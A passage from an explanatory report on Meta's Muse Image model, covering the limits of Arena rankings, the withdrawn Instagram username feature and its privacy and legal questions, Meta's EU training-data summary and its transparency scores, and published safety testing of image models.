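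But voters can reward only what they notice. A wrong date in an infographic about the Moon looks as good as the right one, and few people will scan a QR code to check that it works. This matters especially for Muse Image, because much of its searching and coding is meant to get such details right.

Suppose one model gets the facts in a picture right 90% of the time and another 60%, and their pictures look equally good. If voters always checked the facts, and chose at random when both pictures were right or both wrong, the more accurate model would get 65% of the votes, a lead of about 108 rating points. If voters checked only one comparison in five and chose at random in the rest, its share would fall to 53% and its lead to about 21 points. Another model with slightly nicer lighting could then overtake it.

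The votes also compare whole systems. Muse Image can search the web and revise its drafts, while many competitors generate an image only once. This comparison seems fair to someone choosing a product, who cares about the picture and not how the system made it, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to how good Meta's underlying image model is.

At least one other entrant has such help too. On 21 November, one of Google's entries in an Arena category carried the label "Web Search". GPT Image 2 has a thinking mode in ChatGPT, but Arena's label doesn't show whether voters see results from that mode.

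Extra steps don't guarantee many votes either. Nvidia entered plain and agentic versions of its Cosmos3 image model, which is close to a controlled comparison. On Artificial Analysis the agentic version had 993 points and the plain one 986, a difference well within the margin of error. On Arena they were 14 points apart in mid-November. Muse Image may gain much more from its tools than Cosmos3 does, but Meta has not entered a version without them, so the public votes can't show how much.

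The service supplying a model can also affect its rating, as the same two Nvidia entries show. In June they had 1,062 and 1,052 points on Arena, which was then using copies served by the reseller fal. On 4 August Arena switched their scores to the models' native service. By November they had 1,164 and 1,150, about 100 points more. The confidence intervals in June were only ±10 because they covered chance in the votes, not possible differences in performance between suppliers.

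### Corrections and criticism

Arena corrects for some biases it finds in its data. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of ordinary chat sessions into votes between two random models. Voters in these sessions favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit. If the left-hand answer wins 53% of the votes between equal models, the fit treats being on the left as worth about 21 points and subtracts this from the model's apparent lead. Arena announced these corrections in May for text, vision, search and documents, and didn't mention images or video. Because tastes vary with the subject, Arena also publishes separate rankings for categories such as art. Image editing has had the same seven categories as text-to-image since 30 July.

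The best-known outside criticism concerns testing before release and centres on Meta. In April 2025, Meta reached second place in Arena's text ranking with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which was not the version people could download. Arena said Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and it tightened the rules.

Later that month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta had tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4. They argued that large companies could try many versions and publish only the best score. Arena disputed several of the paper's figures and replied that any developer could test models before release, so a company that chose to submit fewer was not being treated unfairly.

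The objection has some force even if every developer has the same access, for the same reason that best-of-N works. With about 2,000 votes for each version, chance typically moves a rating by about 7 or 8 points. A developer that tested 27 equally good versions and reported the highest score would gain about 15 points on average without improving anything. It is not known whether Meta tested several versions of Muse Image. The model's November rating is based on more than 62,000 votes, nearly all cast after the launch, so this kind of luck should affect it very little.

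### Tests with a right answer

Some tests avoid the problem of taste by using tasks that a model either completes or fails. Willison (2025) describes a collection of editing tasks, one of which is to remove all the brown sweets from a glass bowl. Of the models tested, only Qwen-Image-Edit succeeded. A voter comparing two attractive images might easily miss a remaining brown sweet. The collection predates Muse Image.

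Researchers have built more systematic tests. *WiseEdit* (2026) includes tasks that ask a model to rearrange several objects from left to right according to a complicated instruction, or to make several changes in one edit. These tasks would be a good way to test Muse Image, which Meta promotes for following instructions faithfully. But Meta's launch post contains only Arena rankings and internal comparisons, with no score on GenEval or any other benchmark that checks images against a list of requirements.

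On OpenRouter's set of fixed prompts, Muse Image did well at single, clearly described edits and less well at combining four references. The set has only one prompt for each task.

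## The Instagram feature Meta withdrew after three days

Much of the public argument in the week Muse Image launched was about a feature that used Instagram photos. Users of the Meta AI app could type the username of a public Instagram account in a prompt, and Muse Image would use that account's photos to make a new picture. The feature covered adults with public accounts unless they opted out, and Meta didn't tell them when somebody used their photos. Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July 2026, three days after introducing it.

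### What happened when someone typed a username

Meta has deleted its description of the feature, but MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) reproduces it. Meta invited people to "bring specific Instagram profiles right into your images" by typing an @ sign and a username. It suggested using the feature for event invitations, mock-ups of joint creative projects and personalised graphics.

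Suppose Anna wanted a birthday card showing her friend Ben as an astronaut. She described it in the Meta AI app and included Ben's username. Meta's software had to check that Ben's account was public, that he was an adult and that he hadn't switched the permission off. It then fetched photos from his account, presumably passing them to Muse Image as reference images, and the model drew an astronaut with Ben's face. Anna could download or post the card without having a photo of Ben or asking him.

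Meta hasn't explained how the software chose among an account's photos. Most accounts show several people, so if Ben mainly posted pictures of his sister, the astronaut might have ended up with her face. His profile photo may have helped the software pick the right person, since the same permission covered it and his posts.

The feature evidently worked on famous people too. A reporter from the technology site Gizmodo used it to make pictures of his friends and of Mark Zuckerberg without anyone's permission, according to *Meta разреши на ИИ да взема снимки от Instagram*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Sega.

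### Who was included and how to opt out

A Meta spokesperson, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Instagram users raise privacy concerns over Meta's AI image tool*, said the feature automatically excluded private accounts and those of users under 18. Adults with public accounts were included by default.

Both exclusions depended on who owned the account, not who was in the photos. A father with a public account might have posted hundreds of pictures of his daughter, and her age would not have excluded them. An interviewee in TMJ4's *Your public Instagram posts and reels could be reused* called children in adults' public photos a "gray area". The exclusions also didn't protect friends, former partners and passers-by who appeared in someone else's public photos, and those without an Instagram account had no setting to change.

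To opt out, account holders opened the Instagram app's settings, went to "Sharing and reuse" and turned off two switches, one for posts and one for reels, which are Instagram's short videos. They could also make the whole account private, but that would have made it much harder for a photographer or a shop to find customers on Instagram.

The two switches covered more than AI. Their label referred both to reuse on Instagram and to AI features at Meta, and reuse includes ordinary remixes, in which one user builds a new post around another's. A dancer who wanted fans to remix her reels but didn't want them to make AI pictures of her apparently couldn't allow the remixes and still block the pictures.

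Some people also had trouble with the switches. MacRumors warned that Meta was still rolling them out, so users might not find them right away. The Free Press Journal describes a screen recording in which a switch kept turning itself back on, and the user who posted it said only making the account private had worked. This may have been an ordinary software fault, but it weakened Meta's claim that people could easily control the feature.

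### Notifications and images already made

Instagram told account holders on its help page that "you will not be notified about content created using AI features at Meta", as quoted in Android Authority's *Got a public Instagram account?* (2026). Some reports said otherwise, probably confusing this content with ordinary remixes, for which Instagram can notify the original poster.

Opting out applied only to future images. Android Authority and MacRumors reported that pictures already made from an account's photos would remain even if the owner turned off the switches. Android Authority added that making the account private wouldn't remove them either.

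The two rules made each other worse. Ben could not ask Anna to delete a picture he did not know about, and he had no list of people who had used his account. Meta could in principle have deleted the copies on its own servers, but not a copy that Anna had downloaded and sent to someone else.

Meta's withdrawal notice doesn't mention existing images. Pixsy's *Meta's Muse Image and your Instagram photos* (2026), updated in October, states that Meta still hadn't said it had removed them. Pixsy sells a service that searches the web for copies of people's photos, so it benefits when people worry about how their photos are used, but its statement is consistent with what Meta has published.

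### From launch to withdrawal

Meta published its announcement for ordinary users at 11:05 am Pacific time on Tuesday, 7 July. By the next morning, technology sites were explaining how to opt out. In the top-rated comment under MacRumors' article, a reader wrote that the feature "should be criminal". Another reader worried about appearing in AI images because other people had posted photos of him at parties, which his own settings would not have prevented.

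On Thursday, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members and all other Instagram users to opt out, and published instructions for doing so. Hannah Einbinder, an Emmy-winning actor from *Hacks*, told her Instagram followers that the setting had been turned on automatically and urged them to turn it off.

The talent agency CAA asked Meta to change the default. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, it called for "clear, documented consent" before anyone used a person's name, image, voice or creative work. CAA also wanted artists to be able to set conditions, monitor how people used their likeness and prevent false endorsements. A yes-or-no switch would not have met those demands, even if Meta had set it to "no" by default.

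Advocacy groups objected on behalf of ordinary people. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said people shouldn't discover that their face had become "raw material for someone else's AI experiment". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also argued that Meta should ask people for permission first.

Meta initially defended the feature, telling Axios that its image tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. Alexandr Wang, the head of MSL, was more cautious. He told Axios that Meta was receiving "a lot of the feedback" and considering what to do next with the product.

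Meta added a note to its announcement at 3:45 pm on Friday, 10 July, a little under 77 hours after publishing it. Meta wrote that it had meant to provide a useful creative tool and give people control over whether others could reference their public content. It added that it had heard the feature "missed the mark" and that the feature was no longer available. Reuters reported that day that SAG-AFTRA had welcomed the decision as "the responsible thing to do" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*).

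Meta has not explained why it removed the feature instead of changing the default to opt-in, as CAA and SAG-AFTRA had asked. One possible reason is that the feature would have been much less useful if it only worked with people who had opted in. Almost nobody would have done so in the first weeks, so Anna would usually have found that Ben wasn't available.

### The case for the feature

Meta argued that it had built a creative tool that drew on public content and came with a control. That argument has more merit than the reaction suggests.

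The photos were public, and Instagram users could already reuse them. According to a 2024 copy of Instagram's help page, anyone on the service could remix a public account's photos, feed videos and reels unless the owner had turned this off. Meta could reasonably see the new feature as another kind of remix under the same setting. But the 2024 page limited remixing to material shared after remixing became available, and the 2026 version's sentence about AI has no such limit.

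Anna could also have made the same card without the feature, by uploading a screenshot of Ben's profile to Meta AI or a competitor's image generator. No software would then have checked whether Ben was an adult or had opted out. If people are going to make such pictures anyway, a feature that checks both arguably protects Ben better than the screenshot method does.

Most of the pictures would probably have been harmless, like the joke birthday cards friends have long made for each other without asking permission. A rule requiring permission in advance stops these along with the abuses, while a filter for sexual or defamatory pictures in principle stops only the abuses.

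### The case against it

Critics mainly argued that agreeing to let others see a photo does not mean agreeing to let them make new pictures of the person in it. The TMJ4 interviewee thought most people were used to others viewing, liking and sharing their public photos, but not to having them turned into "a whole new image". Unlike a shared photo, a generated one can show Ben at a political rally he never attended, and people who know him might believe it.

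The filters Meta described don't resolve this objection. An actor might object strongly to a picture of herself holding a brand of vodka because she doesn't drink or has a contract with another brand, even though the picture isn't violent or sexual and may not be defamatory. Only she knows which pictures she would refuse, so a general filter can't decide for her.

The screenshot argument is also weaker than it looks. Determined people could already make such pictures, but the feature reduced the work to typing a name. The software may also have had dozens of photos to draw on, which would usually give a better likeness than one screenshot. Less work and a better likeness would both have helped fraudsters. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, lists impersonation among the main concerns.

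The default mattered most because most people never change one. If only 5% of account holders ever open a given setting, an opt-out feature includes at least 95% of them and an opt-in feature at most 5%, whatever they think of it. Meta in effect treated leaving the setting alone as permission. That is hard to defend when the setting was a few days old, some users couldn't yet see it, and it covered something nobody had in mind when they opened their account. If Meta had announced the setting months earlier and reminded people of it, leaving it alone would have been better evidence of consent, though still not strong evidence.

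Meta's choice not to notify people seems the hardest to defend. An alert would have let Ben laugh at the card or complain about it, and it would have discouraged people who didn't want to be caught. It would also have taken Meta very little work, since Instagram already alerts people to likes, comments and tags.

### How other products asked permission

Meta had used an opt-in design two years earlier. Its *AI Disclosures* (2024) set out terms for a feature that made pictures of the user in imagined settings. Users supplied their own photos and promised that nobody else was in them. They could opt out later by deleting the photos.

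OpenAI went further with its Sora video app, which opened in the autumn of 2025 and has since closed. To appear in other people's videos, users recorded themselves so the app could confirm who they were. They then chose who could use the resulting "cameo".

| | Meta's pictures of yourself (2024) | Sora cameos (2025) | Account mentions (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Off until the user supplies photos | Off until the user makes a recording | On for adults with public accounts |
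| Who could use the likeness | The user | People the user chose | Anyone with access to the feature |
| Could the person see the results? | Yes, having made them | Yes, including other people's drafts | Not unless someone showed them |
| Ways out | Delete the photos | Withdraw permission, delete videos | Turn off two switches; old images stay |

Meta's idea could work with consent, as it did in Sora, where people could put a friend into a scene if the friend had agreed. The friend could view the result and delete it.

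Sora also shows the limits of asking permission. Early users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. OpenAI said it regretted this, and in October 2025 it promised stronger safeguards in a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, including CAA. The cameo system controlled the likenesses people had recorded for it, but a video model can also learn a famous face from its training data and reproduce it from a description, which is a small risk for Ben because he isn't famous.

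### Training, fetching and uploading

Reports on Muse Image often confuse three uses of a photo: training a model on it, fetching it when someone types a username, and uploading it with a prompt.

A model is trained before anyone can use it, and the finished model normally doesn't use the training photos again. Which?'s consumer guide *How to stop Meta tracking you through Instagram* explains that Meta can train its generative models on adults' public photos, captions and posts, and that people have to opt out of this separately. Whether Muse Image was trained on such photos is a question about Meta's training data.

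When someone wrote a prompt, the account-mention feature fetched photos from a particular account and used them for the requested picture only. The feature would have worked equally well if Meta had never trained on Instagram posts, because the model only needed the general ability to draw a person from reference photos.

A photo the user uploads may show the user, a friend who has agreed, or a stranger whose picture the user copied from a profile, and the software can't easily distinguish these cases.

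On 10 July, Meta removed only the ability to fetch photos by username. Its notice announced no change to how it trains models. Users can still upload photos, since Meta's announcement still suggests combining a selfie with a holiday picture. Anna can therefore still make her card from a screenshot, though she has to find the photo herself, and Ben has no setting that prevents this.

CMS makes the usual mistake when it writes that people were concerned about public content being used "to train an AI image generator". Yona, a legal writer for FindLaw, made a different mistake by warning readers that they might appear in AI-generated videos. Meta had only previewed Muse Video at that point, and Muse Image makes only images. The switch for reels let people use someone's videos as source material for those images.

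Because of this mix-up, someone who turned off the switches for posts and reels in July may wrongly believe that this also kept their photos out of Meta's training data. Others may have opted out of training the year before and mistakenly assumed that Muse Image couldn't use their account.

### Questions under European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers photos of identifiable people, including photos they have made public. The regulation could have applied even if nobody in Europe could use the feature. Engadget reported that Muse Image was starting in the United States, but Dent (2026), in *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures*, found the setting switched on by default in France. It is unclear whether the software let American users mention French accounts, but if it did, Meta was processing French people's photos.

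Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one, but it requires a clear affirmative act. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent, so a switch that Meta had already turned on wouldn't either.

Meta would therefore probably have relied on "legitimate interests". This basis doesn't require consent, but the company must show that it has a genuine interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the person's own interests don't outweigh the company's. People can also object, which is roughly what the two switches allowed.

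Meta also relies on legitimate interests for training. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on public posts. The mention feature would have been harder to defend on this basis because its purpose was to produce a picture of a particular person for somebody else, whereas in training one person's photos are a tiny part of an enormous collection. People's reasonable expectations also count, and the reaction in July suggests that few had expected this use. Sora's cameos would also have made it difficult for Meta to argue that the tool needed to include everyone by default.

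The GDPR also bars default settings that make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without any action by the person concerned. Meta could reply that the account holders had already made their photos public. A regulator might answer that they had chosen an audience for their photos but had made no choice about AI images. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta in the EU, set a precedent in 2022 when it fined the company €405 million, partly because children's Instagram accounts were public by default. But that case was about children, whose accounts the mention feature excluded.

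People in the EU can also ask a company to delete data about them, so Ben could presumably have asked Meta to delete the astronaut card from its servers if he had known about it. The GDPR generally requires companies to inform people before using their data for a new purpose, and a help page that few people read is a weak way to do this.

The regulation has stricter rules for biometric data, but these probably didn't apply. They cover data processed to identify a person uniquely, and an ordinary photo doesn't count just because it shows a face. Meta already knew whose account it was from the username, so it didn't need to recognise anyone.

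### Questions under American law

In the United States, people's rights over their likeness come mostly from state law. New York requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade. California has a similar law, with damages of at least $750.

These laws fit the vodka picture well if a company uses it to sell vodka, but they fit the birthday card badly because Anna isn't selling anything. A plaintiff would have to argue that Meta itself was using Ben's likeness commercially by offering it as part of a product that also has paid subscriptions. Meta could answer that the users chose whom to depict. It might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post, though whether this covers pictures that a company's own model generates is disputed.

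Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, comes closer. It covers companies that provide a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. Muse Image has wider uses, but the mention feature had hardly any other purpose when the account belonged to a person. A court would have to decide whether to consider the whole model or only that feature.

Meta has settled claims under biometric data laws in Illinois and Texas over software that recognised faces in Facebook photos. It paid $650 million in an Illinois class action and agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion. Illinois law requires a company to get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

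According to Meta's 2024 terms, the software turned a user's photos into an embedding, a list of numbers describing the user's appearance, and deleted it within seconds. Meta maintained that this wasn't facial recognition and that nobody could use the embedding to identify the user, but it still had users waive any claim under the Illinois and Texas laws.

Ben gave no such waiver when Anna typed his username. If Muse Image also computed an embedding of his face, Meta would have had to rely entirely on the argument that an embedding isn't a biometric identifier. That argument has some support, because a federal appeals court ruled in *Zellmer v. Meta* in June 2024 that the Illinois law doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone. A plaintiff might respond that Meta's software held Ben's username and the embedding of his face at the same time. Meta hasn't said whether the feature used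 face embeddings, so the case for a violation is speculative.

### What followed

Three months after the withdrawal, the switches for posts and reels were still in Instagram's settings, according to Pixsy. They still limited ordinary reuse inside Meta's apps, but it is unclear whether they also governed any remaining AI feature.

Meta updated its technical announcement less thoroughly. In November, the page's description, a short text that search engines can display, still said that Muse Image draws on Instagram for social context, although the post itself no longer did. Meta presumably removed the phrase when it withdrew the feature, but the post has no update note like the one in the announcement for ordinary users.

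*Meta expands content protection to Instagram* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 17 November that a new tool would alert creators on Instagram when other people re-posted their content. This helps someone whose video appears on another account, but it wouldn't have helped Ben, because the astronaut card was a new picture and not a re-post of his.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the episode in its public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), refers to "privacy violations". This isn't evidence that Meta broke any law, because AI wrote the summary and the OECD states that the monitor doesn't represent its official views.

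On 29 July, CMS mentioned regulators' growing expectations but not an inquiry into the feature. It is unclear whether any authority has opened one since, or whether anyone has sued over the feature. Meta's withdrawal wouldn't necessarily prevent an inquiry or a lawsuit, because a complaint could still concern the pictures people made in those three days.

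## What Meta disclosed about training data and safety

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content*, dated 6 July 2026, the day before the launch, lists "publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook" among the data used to train Muse Image.

The document is a form completed by Meta. According to its answers, the training data also included public datasets, data licensed from rightsholders, private datasets from other suppliers, and web pages copied by automated programs called crawlers. Meta also used synthetic (AI-generated) data and people's interactions with its AI. Data collection ended in April 2026.

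Meta wrote its answer about interactions before Muse Image launched, so it presumably means interactions with its earlier AI features, which it also mentions on a general page about training data. On that page, Meta says that public posts help make its models "contextually aware" and that the data may include names and other details people have shared publicly. Neither document gives the share of the data that came from Instagram or Facebook.

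### What EU law requires

Meta had to publish the summary under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights. The summary has to cover every stage of training but doesn't have to list individual works.

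Providers of general-purpose AI models have to use an official template to summarize their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the questions and warns of fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% would be several billion dollars.

The obligation took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article from March 2026, reported that the leading developers still hadn't published any summaries.

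Meta gives 7 July as the date it placed Muse Image on the EU market, so its summary was on time. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index kept by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 such summaries as of December 2026. It also lists 46 models that apparently need a summary but don't have one, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and two Google video models, Veo 3.1 and Gemini Omni. Muse Video is on neither list, which fits with Meta not having released it.

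### How little the ranges reveal

Meta reports the amounts of text, sound and pictures alike in tokens, which the table converts into more familiar units.

| Data | Meta's answer | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | 7,500 to 75 million books |
| Audio | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | 11,000 to 111 million hours |
| Images and video together | More than 10 trillion tokens | At least 610 million pictures, or at least 39 billion |

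The conversions assume 100,000 words per book, 0.75 words per token, and 25 audio tokens per second. For text and audio, the top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom, so a reader can't tell whether Meta used a large town library's worth of text or most of the books ever printed.

The last row has two figures because the number of pictures depends on how many tokens make up each one. Emu, Meta's earlier image model, divided a picture into 128 by 128 positions. If each position counted as a token, 10 trillion tokens would be about 610 million pictures. With an encoder that used 256 tokens per picture, they would be 39 billion. Both figures assume that Meta used no video, and 39 billion is not an upper limit.

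The Commission is partly responsible for this. To protect companies' trade secrets, it offers them three ranges, which it calls "very broad", for each type of data. Open Future, which had proposed its own version of the template, published *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, which criticises the use of approximate ranges instead of precise figures.

The template calls for the number of images and the hours of video separately, but Meta combined the two and answered in tokens, so it is unclear which of the Commission's ranges applies to either. The 610 million pictures would belong in the middle range for images, between 1 million and 1 billion, and the 39 billion in the top range.

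### The missing names

The template also includes a question about the kinds of content in the data, with suggested answers such as photographs, artworks, infographics and logos. Meta gives the same one-sentence description for text, for pictures and video, and for audio. The description mentions "multimodal content" from public sources, third parties and Meta's own services, so readers can't tell whether Muse Image was trained mostly on holiday photos, paintings or advertisements.

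Companies must name every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. Meta names none. If it used no datasets that large, it must have used at least 34 smaller ones for each type of data, which it doesn't claim. It mentions licensed data and public posts from Instagram and Facebook in the space for the names, but neither belongs there, because the template reserves this part for collections that someone else has compiled and that anyone can download for free.

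For crawled data, companies must list the top 10% of all domains by the amount of content they supplied. Meta's summary doesn't list any and instead refers readers to a page for web developers about its crawlers. It gives the end of the collection period but not the beginning.

The answer about synthetic data could have been the most informative part of the document. The template's question covers which models generated the data, including cases where one AI model gives feedback on another's work during reinforcement learning (RL). A full answer might have shown whether Meta trained Muse Image on pictures from Midjourney or Black Forest Labs, whose technology it had licensed, and which model, if any, scored pictures during RL.

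Meta instead refers readers to its general page, which explains why it uses synthetic data but doesn't name any models. One reason is to add labels to existing data, which the template doesn't count as synthetic data.

Meta also seems to be wrong in stating that it used no sources beyond those it had already described. The template's examples of other sources include datasets labelled by people the company hired, and Meta says that "external vendor networks" curated and enriched its data. Meta may have counted this work under another heading.

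### How the AI Accountability Lab scored it

The AI Accountability Lab gave the summary 53.17% for transparency, a C, and 49.66% for usefulness, a D+. Transparency measures how fully and clearly a company provides the required information, and usefulness measures whether people can act on it. The lab's *Methodology* labels a C "Marginal" and a D+ "Inadequate". The usefulness score was a third of a percentage point below a C, so the difference in grades means little.

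The method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which breaks the template down into 242 questions, such as whether the company gives contact details. One researcher marks each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and a second checks the marks. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, based on importance. If a section had just two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a company that answered only the less important one would get 1 point out of 26, or about 4%.

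The researchers chose the scoring weights by judgement, so a different team could reach somewhat different scores. They also generally assume that a company's answers are true unless the document contradicts itself. A high score would therefore not prove that Meta had described its data accurately.

The table compares Muse Image with ChatGPT Images 2.0, using scores from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, which leaves out the decimals. The lab lists ChatGPT Images 2.0 as GPT Images 2.0.

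| Part of the summary | Muse Image: transparency | Muse Image: usefulness | GPT Images 2.0: transparency | GPT Images 2.0: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 67 | 90 | 66 | 90 |
| Public datasets | 32 | 44 | 46 | 7 |
| Private datasets | 72 | 100 | 92 | N/A |
| Crawled data | 55 | 24 | 73 | 24 |
| User data | 72 | 100 | 74 | 50 |
| Synthetic and other data | 15 | 0 | 85 | 58 |
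| Data processing | 66 | 48 | 90 | 57 |
| The document itself | 88 | 65 | 85 | 65 |
| Overall | 53 | 49 | 69 | 42 |

Synthetic data is by far Meta's weakest area and one of OpenAI's better ones. Both companies do badly on crawled data, where a list of websites would help copyright holders most. Meta has the higher overall score for usefulness, but that score is a poor guide to how much detail it gave, because the lab was judging whether people could understand and use the answers. On user data, Meta got full marks for usefulness with a nine-word description, "Data from 1st party services like Facebook and Instagram," and was marked down separately for completeness.

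Some other image models score higher than these two, and some score lower. Adobe Firefly has 71 for transparency and 82 for usefulness, while Midjourney's models have 38 and 45. Bria 3.2 scores highest, with 86 and 95, but its maker reports training only on licensed data. The template requires very little information about licensed data, and more from companies that also crawl the web and use their customers' posts.

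Meta's summaries for Muse Spark and Muse Image have the same scores on six of the eight parts, so Meta probably reused much of the text. Meta reports at least a billion tokens of audio for Muse Image, not counting the soundtracks of videos, even though the model makes no sound. This could mean that the pretraining base it shares with Muse Video already included audio, or only that Meta copied the entry from another summary.

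### What a photographer could learn

According to Meta's summary, the training data for Muse Image included public posts, crawled websites and licensed pictures. A photographer's public Instagram posts, portfolio website and stock agency pictures could therefore all have been used. Judging by the summary, the original training data didn't include anything first published after April 2026.

Even a perfect summary wouldn't tell her whether Meta used a particular photo, because the law doesn't require companies to list individual works. A complete list of the top domains could show her whether Meta had crawled the agency's website, though her own site would probably be too small to appear. The template also doesn't require Meta to name the agencies it has licensed pictures from.

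The Commission recommends that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they crawled a particular website, but this is voluntary. Meta doesn't mention such a service in its summary.

A copyright owner would find it hardest to learn whether Meta had respected her wishes. EU copyright law generally lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved the right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits companies that sign it to respecting these reservations, but Meta states in the summary that it hasn't signed.

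Signing is voluntary, so Meta broke no rule by refusing. But the template also includes a question about what the company did to respect reservations, and the answer matters more when the company has made no commitment. Meta again refers to its page about crawlers. Elsewhere it writes that its crawlers are "designed to respect standard web protocols", which presumably include the file listing pages that crawlers should avoid. Following that file wouldn't protect copies of her photos that other people had posted on their own sites.

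Meta also does not say whether it considers the photos protected. On its general page, it responds to a question about copyright by saying that the data's status depends on the data and the applicable law.

In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries or taken part in informal talks with the office. The Commission hasn't named the companies, but Meta probably wasn't among them because it had published a summary by then. There is no known decision on whether Meta's summary is detailed enough.

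### No safety report for Muse Image

Meta has published safety reports on its language models but apparently none on Muse Image or Muse Video. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) appeared in April, and the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) followed in June, covering a version that may amplify the model's existing abilities. Meta had promised that such reports would include its risk assessments, test results and reasons for releasing a model. It made that promise alongside stricter standards for its "most capable models", and it may not count an image model among them.

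The existing reports are somewhat relevant because Muse Spark helps plan Muse Image's pictures. If Muse Spark refuses a dangerous request, Muse Image may never generate a picture. But tests of written answers can't measure how often an image model produces sexual pictures of real people, or whether a filter catches them. Meta's two July announcements contain no such measurements.

### What OpenAI measured

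OpenAI has published such figures for both of its 2026 image models. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes checks at several points. Software screens the request before the model starts. A second AI model examines the text and any pictures going into the image generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

To test these checks, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules, such as those on violence or sexual content. It ran the prompts through the image model and had an automated grader judge each picture ten times. It then counted how many of the rule-breaking pictures the checks would have stopped.

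| | Without thinking mode | With thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the checks | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

OpenAI trained the thinking version to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture, so it drew far fewer offending pictures. The checks caught a smaller share of those that remained, perhaps because they were harder to recognise, and the overall result was almost the same. Muse Image also reasons before it draws, but it is unknown whether this makes it safer in the same way.

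OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) repeats the evaluation for the two models behind Images 2.5. The checks would have let through an unsafe picture for 1.09% of prompts with GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The 1.64% is nearly twice the figure in the April card, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the prompts and settings.

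Some of the categories were small. For extremism, OpenAI reports 2.56% for Images 2.0 and zero for both newer models. Those percentages would be consistent with a set of 39 prompts, and if so, the improvement was a single picture. A low rate also gives limited protection against a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about two thirds of the time. OpenAI says it suspends some accounts when it detects repeated misuse.

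OpenAI also considered whether pictures could help people make biological weapons. For Images 2.0, an expert found a few infographics accurate enough to potentially help a beginner, so OpenAI added a filter and tested it on 772 pictures. It kept similar precautions for the 2.5 models, although they scored below its threshold for high risk. The same question applies to Muse Image, which can also research a subject and draw a detailed diagram of it.

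OpenAI wrote the prompts and ran the tests itself, and it warns that the automated grader may make mistakes. Meta has published no comparable figures, so these results don't show that ChatGPT is safer than Muse Image. In the second card, OpenAI is hardly more open than Meta about training data, describing its sources in one sentence without naming any.

### The safeguards Meta names

Meta has described its safeguards only in general terms. At launch, TNW mentioned precautions against pictures that violate Meta's policies, and ICTbusiness' *Meta Unveils Muse Image AI Model* reported that these cover child sexual abuse material. Meta also told Axios about protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. In the training summary, Meta reports filtering the data and taking "proactive measures" to keep out illegal content, but it doesn't describe those measures. Muse Image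 adds an invisible watermark to pictures, and developers can choose between two levels of moderation. These accounts don't explain how the safeguards work or how often they fail.

Outsiders have tested very little of what Meta disclosed. In Digital Camera World's *Instagram's controversial AI won't just copy your face*, a photographer tried the Instagram feature before Meta withdrew it. The photographer had already turned off reuse, and Meta AI refused to make a picture of them, even when they were logged in to their own account. It did make a convincing likeness of someone else whose settings allowed it. This handful of attempts is modest evidence that the opt-out worked, but it didn't test the filters for violent or sexual content.

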